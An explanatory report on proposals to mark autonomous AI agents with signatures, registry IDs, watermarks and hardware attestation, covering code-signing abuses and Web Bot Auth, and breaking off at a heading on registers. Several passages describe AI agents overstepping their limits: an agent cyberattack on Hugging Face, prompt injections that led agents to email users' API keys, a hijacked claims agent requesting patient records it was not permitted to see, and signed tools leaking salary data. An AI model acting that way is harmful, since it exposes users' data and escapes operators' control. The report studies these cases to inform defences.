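# Mandatory signatures and watermarks for autonomous AI agents, and the actors who will not use them

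## What it means to mark an autonomous agent

An autonomous AI agent is software built around an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending requests or running code, with little human direction. A mark is anything someone deliberately attaches to an agent, or builds into it, to identify it. It may be a cryptographic signature, an identifier from a register, or a hidden statistical pattern in what the agent does. Several governments and researchers propose to make marks compulsory, so that the victim of a fraud or break-in by an agent can find whoever is responsible.

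Agents already account for a noticeable share of online activity. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, as reporting in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. They also discuss a cyberattack that OpenAI agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but if an operator takes care to stay anonymous, the victim of an attack could have nobody to pursue.

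### The parts of an agent

In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) compare AI agents with older automation such as trading bots and ad-buying systems, whose designers fixed the objective and the permitted actions in advance. An AI agent, by contrast, breaks a loosely worded goal into its own steps and revises them as it goes. Tang and Saadé also warn about the word "agent", which in law means someone who has authority to act for another person and may bind that person by contract. An AI agent is an agent only in the computing sense and has no legal personality, so any trace has to end at a human being or an organisation.

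An agent has several components, and a rule on marking must specify which ones it covers. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. On its own, it only turns inputs into outputs. The code around it, often called scaffolding, gives it instructions and memory and passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore does not count a model alone as an agent.

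A running instance is one copy of all this at work for one user, with its own history and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a process on a computer, where the same program can run many times under different process numbers. Instances of the same agent can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or if an attacker hijacks one of them.

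Each instance involves three parties. The developer builds the model or the agent, the operator (called the "deployer" in much of the literature) runs it, and the user is the person or body it acts for. One company may fill all three roles, but they are often split. Microsoft, for example, put GPT-4, which OpenAI developed, into its own products. A law that requires a mark naming "the responsible party" therefore leaves unclear which of the three the mark must name.

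### Where the mark sits

A mark can sit in an agent's program file, in its model, in each message it sends, or in the pattern of its actions, and a mark in each place identifies something different.

| Place of the mark | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program file | Who released the code, and whether anyone has altered it since | Who is running this copy, and for whom |
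| Model | Which model is at work | Which of its many copies acted, and on whose instructions |
| Each message | Whose key signed the message | Whether the agent was following its user's wishes |
| Pattern of actions | Which marked system probably produced the behaviour | Usually the user, and sometimes the exact instance |

Suppose an agent buys concert tickets with stolen card numbers. A signature on its program file leads to a developer who may have given the same software to thousands of people. A mark in the model leads to a company whose model is used in thousands of unrelated agents. A signature on the purchase request leads to whoever holds the signing key, most likely the operator, who may know the customer. If only a log of the agent's steps survives, a pattern in those steps may be the only mark left to look for.

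*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it, and argues that confusing them leads to solutions to the wrong problem. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model-level identity, even if they behave very differently. A certificate for a running process "authenticates the container and not the content", meaning that it shows a trusted process is connected but gives no assurance about what that process will do next. According to figures the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that give software access to a service. Where agents share a key, the logs may not show which one acted.

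### Hashes, keys and digital signatures

Most marks that a service can immediately check use digital signatures, which combine a hash with a pair of keys.

A hash function takes a file or message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole file. It doesn't show who made the file, because anyone can compute it.

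The keys supply that link. A private key is a secret number, and a public key is a related number that its owner can publish. A computer generates the two together, but working back from the public key to the private one must be computationally infeasible, according to course notes from Rutgers University.

Take an agent that sends an airline the message *m*, "book two seats". Signing and checking go like this:

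1. The sender's software computes the hash of the message, *h* = H(*m*).
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*), and sends *m* and *s* together.
3. The airline computes the hash of the message it has received and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*). The result is "valid" only if the signature matches both the key and the message.

If someone changes "two" to "twenty" in transit, the hash changes and the check fails. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes the last step as decrypting the sender's hash with the public key and comparing it with a new hash of the received message. That description fits RSA, an older signature scheme. Newer schemes test an equation instead, with the same result.

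According to the *digital signature* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms, a properly implemented signature provides evidence of the data's origin, evidence that nobody has altered the data, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A signature does not keep a message secret, so anyone who intercepts the message can read it unless the sender also encrypts it.

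Checking an agent's signature shows only which key made it. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, so a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't identify anyone. Linking a key to a name requires a registry, a trusted record of whom each key or agent ID belongs to and whether it is still valid. Someone who steals a private key can also produce signatures that pass every check.

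Security staff also use "signature" in another sense, which NIST's *signature* entry defines as a recognisable pattern associated with an attack, such as a string of bytes in a virus. Defenders extract these patterns from hostile software against its author's wishes, whereas a key holder adds a digital signature on purpose. A product that offers "signature-based detection" of agents may therefore have nothing to do with a law that requires agents to sign.

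### Agent IDs, watermarks and fingerprints

An agent ID is a lasting identifier that an agent presents to the services it deals with, together with data on who is responsible for the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a container for a unique string and a set of attributes, which might include the operator's name, past incidents, test results, or a link to the agent that created this one.

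Without cryptography, an ID is only a claim, because an attacker can copy the string. The same paper distinguishes three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. An encrypted connection protects against alteration, and a digital signature against forgery. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID also requires tying it to the specific outputs of a specific instance. Even then, the recipient has to trust the issuer, who may have made a mistake.

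A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an agent's outputs or choices that can be found with a detection key. Most work on watermarks covers text and images, which are only part of what an agent does. *AgentMark* (2026) notes that a watermark in content gives no direct evidence of how an agent planned its actions, and that a mark in text may disappear once the response becomes a command to a tool. Newer schemes therefore place the pattern in the agent's choice of actions. These watermarks are more useful as evidence in an investigation than as a credential for granting access. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026), which proposes one such scheme, calls watermarks "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure".

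A fingerprint is a trait that identifies an agent without having been added to it, such as its timing or style of work. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes watermarking, which inserts a secret signal, from fingerprinting, which measures behaviour that already exists. The paper's method gives a coding agent test tasks and compares its behaviour with reference samples. A fingerprint is not a mark in the sense used here, but it needs no cooperation from the developer or operator, so it can still be used when they refuse to mark an agent.

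### What a mark is for

The simplest purpose of an identifier is to tell others that they are dealing with an agent, without having to specify which one. A person on the telephone may want to know this, and so may a website that treats automated visitors differently.

Tracing an agent's action to someone responsible requires a link to a legal person, though the link need not be public. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of scam calls. A user's agent creates sub-agents, possibly through several operators, and the sub-agents place calls through a telephone service, which stores their IDs with its call records. When victims complain, the police trace the sub-agents to the parent agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues note that the police might have found the user by tracking internet addresses, so in this case the IDs mostly save time. A scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing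 an operator that issues none or by running the agent at home, unless the telephone service refuses to serve agents without IDs.

The remaining purpose is to stop a particular agent, which requires a mark that identifies one instance and stays the same across services. In another of the paper's cases, a recommendation agent malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If the forums all report the same ID to the operator, the operator can shut that instance down, though the scheme fails if the operator ignores the complaints.

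### How the proposal developed

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, led the three papers that gave the idea most of its present form. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presented identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, because an identifier could accompany everything an agent puts out, including its requests to other services. It left open the design choices of which outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it and how exactly it should single out an agent, and it did not call for immediate adoption.

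Later in 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* proposed giving each running instance of an agent its own ID, modelled on the tail number of an aircraft, which identifies one particular aeroplane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The paper recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. It suggested that a financial service might slow down agents that show no ID but should still let them in.

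By 2025 the ID had become one piece of a larger design. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* added "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a vehicle register link a car to a driver. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only to people entitled to it. Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, which means the first adopters benefit fairly little.

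The idea reached a much wider group in 2026, when that year's Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under "traceable identity", one of the report's ten principles, each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. The identifier should let counterparties check whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and support intervention when something goes wrong. The report is not binding. It also notes that compliance with identification norms is uneven, and that some popular agents disregard robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch.

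Hadfield and colleagues report a design from an August 2026 workshop. Each agent shows a pseudonym, which a third-party registry can connect to a legal person when necessary. They want the system, unlike registries for aircraft and cars, to handle agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

### Agents that carry no mark

Under all these proposals, a valid mark is evidence that somebody with a known key, or a known place in a register, has put their name to an agent, but a missing mark alone does not show why it is missing. An unmarked request to a website may come from a person, an ordinary script of the kind that has run for decades without an ID, a student's home-made agent, or a company in a country that has no marking rule. Another system may have stripped the mark along the way, or a criminal may have left it off. How much can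 be inferred from a missing mark depends largely on how many honest agents carry marks, and at the start of any scheme few will.

Open-weight models make the problem permanent. Their parameters can be downloaded, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change them. Early proposals relied on operators, who see everything their agents receive and send and can attach an identifier to it. Chan and colleagues could reasonably expect this to cover much of the activity in 2024, when the most capable models were available only through operators. They also noted that a malicious actor could assemble an agent from downloadable parts to escape detection. Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks.

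Someone who runs such a model at home is developer, operator and user at once, and controls every place where a mark could be added. That person can delete the signing step from the code, decline to register, and retrain the model to weaken a watermark. Lawmakers cannot later recall the copies already on private machines.

Many people run their own models for ordinary reasons such as cost, research or privacy. If services start requiring IDs, these users will need an easy way to get one or will have to go back to a commercial operator. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates to websites, but leave the practical details to later work.

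## Signing an agent's code and proving what is running

The most literal way to mark an agent is to sign its program file. Software publishers have signed ordinary programs since the 1990s, so anyone drafting a rule for agents can check how well the practice has worked.

### How code signing works

Code signing applies a digital signature to a program file and adds a certificate, a document in which a third party vouches for the owner of the key. On Windows it goes roughly like this:

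1. The publisher's software hashes the finished program and signs the hash with the publisher's private key.
2. It attaches the signature to the file, together with a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities and confirms which public key belongs to whom.
3. When someone installs or opens the program, Windows verifies the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its list.
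4. If the key leaks, or the publisher turns out to be a fraud, the authority revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any longer.

The hash can't cover the whole file, because the publisher adds the signature after computing the hash. *ConnectUnwise* (Go and Hahn, 2025) explains that Windows leaves out the certificate table and a few related fields. That table has room for arbitrary data, which anyone can change without invalidating the signature.

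Publishers usually add a timestamp from an independent server to show that they signed a program while their certificate was valid. The timestamp keeps old software working after the certificate expires, but it can also leave a gap in revocation by letting programs signed before the certificate was revoked keep passing the check.

### Devices that refuse unsigned programs

An iPhone or a game console will not run a program that fails its signature check. The manufacturer builds a public key into the hardware. The start-up code uses that key to check the operating system, which then checks each program before running it. The owner cannot turn these checks off through the ordinary settings. People do find flaws that let them get around the checks, but a flaw often works only on certain models and only until the next update. This system works because one company designs the hardware, controls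 the operating system and decides whose signatures to accept. A government that wanted every agent on such a device to carry a signature could mostly achieve this by regulating that company.

PCs and servers are built to run whatever their owners put on them, including programs the owners have just written. Windows warns about many unsigned downloads, but the user can usually dismiss the warning. A typical Linux server doesn't check for a signature when it starts a program. Many agents are scripts, which are text files that an interpreter such as Python runs. The operating system may check the interpreter's signature, but it usually doesn't check the script.

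Fear of breaking old software has also kept the checks loose. *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025), a blog post by a former Microsoft product manager who oversaw the company's code-signing system, describes how attackers found a way to add malicious code to signed Windows programs without invalidating the signature. Microsoft released a fix in 2013 but made it optional, because stricter checks could have disabled thousands of programs that businesses relied on. In 2022 it confirmed that the fix would stay optional.

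An organisation can set up its own computers to run only software from approved publishers, and a cloud host could require the same of its customers. But someone who owns a server can leave the check off and run an unsigned agent.

### What code signing has stopped and what got through

Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran, is the best-known case of malware with a valid signature. Its makers used certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, to make its drivers, which run with the operating system's own privileges, look legitimate. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the first driver with Realtek's signature to 25 January 2010. A security firm reported the worm on 17 June, and Verisign, the certificate authority, revoked the Realtek certificate on 16 July. The next day another firm found a Stuxnet driver with JMicron's signature,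 and Verisign revoked that certificate on 22 July. The Realtek certificate had remained valid for almost six months after the first driver was signed with it, including a month after the worm was reported.

According to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, published by the security company Kaspersky, the attackers' signed drivers already in circulation would still load without any warning after the revocation, and the attackers had lost only the ability to sign new ones. The two companies' genuine drivers also kept working. Revoking everything signed with those keys could have disabled hardware in many customers' computers.

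Since 2023 industry rules have required publishers to keep their signing keys in dedicated hardware, which makes theft harder. The rules don't stop attackers who can do without a stolen key, as a series of attacks in 2025 showed. ConnectWise sells ScreenConnect, a program that lets support staff control a customer's computer remotely. Its installers kept their settings in the part of the file that Windows leaves out of the hash. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company said this let it tell each copy which server to contact without invalidating the signature.

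Around March 2025, attackers began a new wave of abuse of ConnectWise's signed installers. Go and Hahn compared two of the installers and found that they differed substantially only in the certificate table. An attacker could edit the settings there to connect the program to their own server, give it a Google Chrome icon and hide the signs of a remote session. Some versions displayed a fake Windows update screen, probably so that victims would leave their computers on. ConnectWise's signature stayed valid despite these changes, and in May most antivirus products still did not detect the altered installers as malware.

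A certificate authority revoked the certificate in June, and ConnectWise moved the settings into separate files. According to ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect Certificate Updates* (2025), customers who run the software on their own servers now have to sign their own copies, which ties each copy to the party that configured it. But Go and Hahn report that attackers kept abusing the new installers. *ConnectUnwise*, a conference summary from AVAR, an association of antivirus researchers, notes that many variants were still circulating after the revocation.

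Atera, which makes a similar product, signed each customised installer itself. Anyone with an email address could open a trial account and receive an installer linked to it, with Atera's valid signature. Unmitigated Risk calls this effectively a public malware-signing service, because Windows could not distinguish Atera's regular customers from an attacker who had signed up minutes earlier.

Criminals have also obtained certificates under false names. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that created more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, long enough to sign a customer's malware, and the group could then get another. Its customers included ransomware gangs, one of which distributed a fake Microsoft Teams installer. According to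 *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), also from Microsoft, the operators kept adapting as the company closed their accounts and revoked their certificates, until Microsoft disrupted the service in May 2026.

Stricter identity checks do not reliably prevent malware from being signed. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) reports malware signed with an Extended Validation certificate in the name of a company called TrustConnect Software. This type of certificate requires more thorough vetting.

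Still, Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars to have their malware signed, presumably because unsigned malware worked less well. Code signing makes attacks more expensive and reliably exposes changes to the parts of a file that the hash covers. A compulsory signature on agents would probably do both. But an investigator who follows the signature may arrive at a company whose key was stolen, a vendor whose product was reconfigured, or a person whose identity was used by someone else.

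### Why agents are harder to sign

ConnectWise got into trouble because unsigned settings controlled how its signed program behaved. Developers build agents that way on purpose. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt (the written instructions the model receives), tools and memory, and much of this is outside the program file.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex gets its prompt from a remote server and keeps a built-in copy only as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the installed program, its hash or its signature. Another agent, OpenDev, assembles its prompt at startup from sections of text chosen to fit the circumstances, and later adds memories and tool results to the model's context (*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, 2026). Two copies of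 the same release, started in different projects, can therefore have different instructions from the start.

Many agents send each request to a model on a provider's servers, and neither the agent's publisher nor its user can tell from the program file what is running there. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identity for an agent, builds up a good reputation and then quietly swaps in a malicious model. Recording the model's hash in the agent's identity document doesn't prevent this if nobody compares the hash with the model in use. The paper proposes watching for changes in the agent's behaviour instead.

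Every copy of a release also has the same hash, and Ramil and colleagues know of no reliable way to tell apart thousands of structurally identical agents.

A developer could sign more of the agent's parts, such as each version of the prompt and each approved tool. Memory is harder to sign because it changes at nearly every step. The machine running the agent would need its own key to sign it, and whoever controls the machine could use that key to sign anything.

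A signed tool can still leak data. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* with tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. One of their test tools has a valid signature and correctly reads text from scanned documents, but a hidden routine in it keeps a copy of a salary sheet the agent gives it. When the agent later asks the tool to process an invoice, it sends both documents to the text-recognition service, which has permission to see the invoice but not the salaries.

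They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files a tool can open and which servers it can contact. In its strongest configuration, it blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted server, but the hidden routine still leaked data in every trial through the text-recognition service, which was on the permitted list. In another test of 91 variants of malicious tools, a list of permitted servers stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's server but none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

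The remedy that Aun and colleagues propose does not depend on whether the tool is trustworthy. For each call, their system starts fresh copies of the tool, gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, and then discards the copies. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A regulator worried about what signed tools do with people's data might get more from requiring this kind of isolation than from requiring signatures.

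### Attestation

A code signature is created before the program runs. Attestation produces evidence on the machine where the agent is running, so it can reveal that someone has replaced the approved software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that credentials alone leave this gap because an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model on a machine someone has tampered with.

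The evidence comes from the hardware. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to let a developer prove that a safety filter was in place when an agent answered a user. Their procedure works as follows:

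1. The developer loads a program *f*, which contains the filter, into the protected area. The hardware records a measurement *m*, a hash that depends on the code of *f*.
2. The user sends a request *x*. The program passes it to the agent, applies the filter and produces a response *r*. It then computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), a hash of the request and response together.
3. The hardware platform signs a document containing *m* and *d*, with a key that the developer cannot get at.
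4. The user checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker or cloud host, that *m* matches the published code of *f*, and that *d* matches the request and response.

Jin and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer by altering the filter, the signed document or the response, and the user's check caught the change in all 210 trials. Running inside the protected area made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each signed document took about a tenth of a second to produce. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one without the protection, mostly because it needed more memory.

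In this design the measurement covers the filter but not the agent, which the developer keeps private. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere, on its provider's servers. Proving what the whole agent consists of takes a more elaborate system, such as Omega, which Bodea, Misono and colleagues built (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025).

Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose memory the processor protects from the cloud host. The model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection. The processor first records a hash of a small monitoring program. As the machine starts, the system records a hash of each further piece of system software and stops the start-up if any hash differs from the expected value. Omega then hashes the model, the agent's code and the rules on what the agent may do. When the agent finishes a task, Omega hashes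 the user's input and the result, and sends the user a signed report that combines all of these hashes. Each report must contain a fresh random number that the user supplied with the request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Hashing a large model takes time. Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, which is too slow to repeat for every action. Omega therefore stores the results for the parts that stay the same and measures only what is new. Attesting a user's input and the agent's output adds about 0.2 seconds. In tests on web tasks such as shopping and managing an account, each step took on average 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These percentages exclude the time spent on measurements, so the full slowdown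 is somewhat larger.

The prototype also lacked the internal barriers meant to separate agents from the software supervising them, and the tests left out the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the running time. They used an automated tool to prove that a report which passes the user's checks must come from a genuine Omega system, provided the protected hardware works correctly. The design does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware, or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

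Other designs check less, or check something different. Otsuka and colleagues mention a method called SVIP, which aims to show that a particular model produced a particular output. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs, and refuses to start it if anything differs. However, the software makes this comparison without signed evidence from the hardware, and if the agent passes a task to agents in another organisation, nothing checks those agents.

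### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still be harmful. Jin and colleagues tested a filter that caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the filter's code, which has to be public, and design an agent to evade it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

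Approved software can also go wrong because of what it reads. Bodea and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the material given to an agent, such as to email the user's API keys to an outside address. Without restrictions on its tools, the agent made the harmful tool call in about 98% of cases, and the hashes of its code and model would not have changed. Omega stopped these calls with separate rules on which tools the agent could use and how, though in one type of attack it relied on the user to confirm the action.

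An investigator also cannot confirm what an agent did by rerunning the model, because the same input may not produce the same output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment, with software standing in for the security chip, that binds a record of an agent's outcome to the measured state of the machine. Substituting another outcome later breaks the binding. The record therefore shows that the outcome belonged to that machine state, but not that the model had to produce it.

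*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests an agent's observed actions and checks whether they stay within limits derived from the job the agent is permitted to do. This is closer to what a regulator or a victim wants to know, but it depends on somebody setting the right limits in advance.

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever controls the machine. An owner without the protected hardware cannot produce a valid report, and an owner with it can decline to use it. Even an owner who sends reports has physical access to the machine, which makes possible some attacks that Omega's design excludes. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want governments to invest in more robust attestation for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. They also warn of sophisticated attacks by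 open models running on private machines, where no model provider or cloud host could intervene. A power company could require an attestation report before letting an agent into its systems, but an agent could bypass that check by exploiting a software flaw.

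## Signing what an agent sends, and keeping a register of agents

Most services that deal with an agent have access only to its requests, not to the machine it runs on, so the form of marking that companies are now deploying puts the signature in the requests.

Websites have usually recognised bots by the internet address a request came from and by its user-agent string, a line of text that names the software sending it. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud hosts share addresses among customers and reassign them. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which the agent signs its requests.

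### One request through Web Bot Auth

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version of the protocol. If an agent looks up flights on an airline's website, it works like this:

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, on its own web domain.
2. The agent prepares its request and assembles a short text *b*. This contains the airline's domain name, the address of the key directory, the time of signing, an expiry time, a hash that identifies the key, and the label "web-bot-auth". The agent then computes *s* = Sign(private key, *b*).
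3. It sends the request with three extra lines, which hold the signature *s*, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the key directory.
4. The airline's server fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key that matches the hash.
5. The server rebuilds *b* from the request it received and runs Verify(public key, *b*, *s*). The request passes if the signature is valid and the expiry time has not yet come.

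The airline now knows the sender by the address of its key directory, and can log, slow down, admit or block the sender's requests. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

When the key directory doesn't respond, the airline cannot tell whether the signature is genuine. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as neither valid nor forged, because the fault may lie with the operator's web server.

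### What a valid signature leaves open

The minimum signature covers the airline's domain but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Until the signature expires, someone who captures a signed request for the timetable could reuse the signature on a request to cancel a booking with the same airline. The body of a request, which usually holds the details of an order, is unprotected unless the agent also signs a hash of it. Without that hash, an attacker could change "two seats" to "twenty" in the body and the signature would still be valid.

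Meunier and Major encourage agents to sign more than the minimum and recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests an expiry of about a minute, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. A rule that only required operators to "sign requests" would allow the weakest version, so a regulator would have to specify what the signature must cover and how long it may last.

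Even a signature over the whole request identifies only whoever controls the address of the key directory. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the request. They designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

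The specification is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The IETF's history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) lists no later version, and this one expires on 5 March 2027. The draft can change at any time. One of the three extra lines already has a new format, and some deployments still send the old one.

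### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

More companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Rijo reports that Google signs some of its agent's requests, but that Google calls this experimental and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses and treat signatures as a supplement. Amazon signs the web traffic of agents that run on its Bedrock AgentCore service. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Few Muse requests were signed by the end of that month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Visa and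 Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. These reports don't establish what share of all agent requests is signed.

Many websites leave the checking to a company that relays their traffic. Cloudflare validates signatures across its network, but treats an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory with Cloudflare. Akamai validates signatures on its own servers and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the sender.

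The signature often belongs to a platform with many users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents" that take instructions from ordinary users, while the platform that hosts their browsers signs the requests. If an airline traces a fraudulent booking to such a signature, it can identify the platform but not the user. It can then block the whole platform, including its honest users, or ask the platform for help.

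In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. It also announced a coalition to bring the problem to standards bodies, but did not name the members (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

### Tokens that describe the agent

A service needs more than a signature on the request to learn whom an agent works for and what it may do. Many designs for providing this information build on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider, here Google, checks who the user is and gives the website a signed token describing them.

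*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is, despite its name and version number, one author's proposal for similar agent tokens. Each token must give the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and identify whoever most recently delegated authority to the agent. It can also contain the purpose of the task, limits on what the agent may do, and attestation evidence.

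Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate it with an invented hospital, Tokenridge General, which uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token. When the agent contacts the insurer, LLMutual, the insurer's server checks the signature and asks a registry whether the agent's ID is still active. The insurer can rely on some parts of the token more than others:

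| Part of the token | Value | How far the insurer can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Agent85CTQ | The registry confirms that the ID is genuine and active |
| Authorising organisation | Tokenridge General | Depends on how carefully the identity provider checked the hospital |
| Person delegating authority | Angela Smith, a member of staff | Depends on the hospital's own login system |
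| Model | OpenModel-7B | Only a declaration, unless attestation backs it up |
| Permitted actions | Submitting claims | The insurer can compare every request with it |

The insurer admits the agent. While submitting a claim, the agent also requests the patient's past insurance records, which its token does not permit. The insurer's security team notices and blocks it. The team warns the health sector's information-sharing centre about Agent85CTQ and contacts the hospital. The hospital's logs show that the agent had read a malicious prompt and that an attacker had hijacked it, so the hospital shuts it down.

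The token remained valid during the hijack, and the attack was detected only because the agent requested something it wasn't permitted to do. If the attacker had told it to submit invented claims, every request would have matched the token. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent misusing permissions it legitimately holds can look routine in the logs until investigators piece together the whole sequence. The check also depends on the hospital defining the permissions narrowly. With permission to "manage patient accounts", the agent might have obtained the records without anyone noticing.

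Even without an agent ID, the insurer could have used ordinary access rules to refuse the request for records. The ID mainly helped afterward, by showing the insurer whom to call and giving other insurers an identifier to look for.

### How sub-agents inherit authority

Suppose the claims agent creates a sub-agent to check whether the insurer has paid earlier claims. In OIDC-A, the sub-agent's token can contain a delegation chain, a list of grants that runs from the original user to the sub-agent. Each entry records who gave permission, who received it, when, for which actions, and which server confirmed it.

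The insurer checks that the grants are in order of time, that it trusts each server, and that whoever received one grant gave the next. It also checks that permissions never grow along the way. If *S*₀ is the set of permissions Angela Smith holds, *S*₁ the set she gives the agent and *S*₂ the set the agent passes on, the rule is

*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀.

Suppose Angela is allowed to submit claims, check payments and read records, but gives the agent only the first two permissions. The agent can let its sub-agent check payments. If the sub-agent's token also permitted reading records, the insurer would reject the chain, even though Angela is allowed to read them.

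Making such tokens compulsory would leave three gaps. First, OIDC-A makes the chain optional and requires a token to identify only the most recent delegator. A sub-agent's most recent delegator is another agent, so a trace from a token without a chain would not reach Angela unless the hospital had kept good logs. Second, the entries in the chain need not be individually signed. If they aren't, the insurer has to trust whoever issued the final token to have recorded the earlier steps honestly. Third, the rule limits kinds of action but not totals. An agent with a $500 budget could pass the same limit to each of ten sub-agents, which could together spend $5,000 unless something keeps a running total.

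Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through a remote browser, where both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

### Who keeps the register

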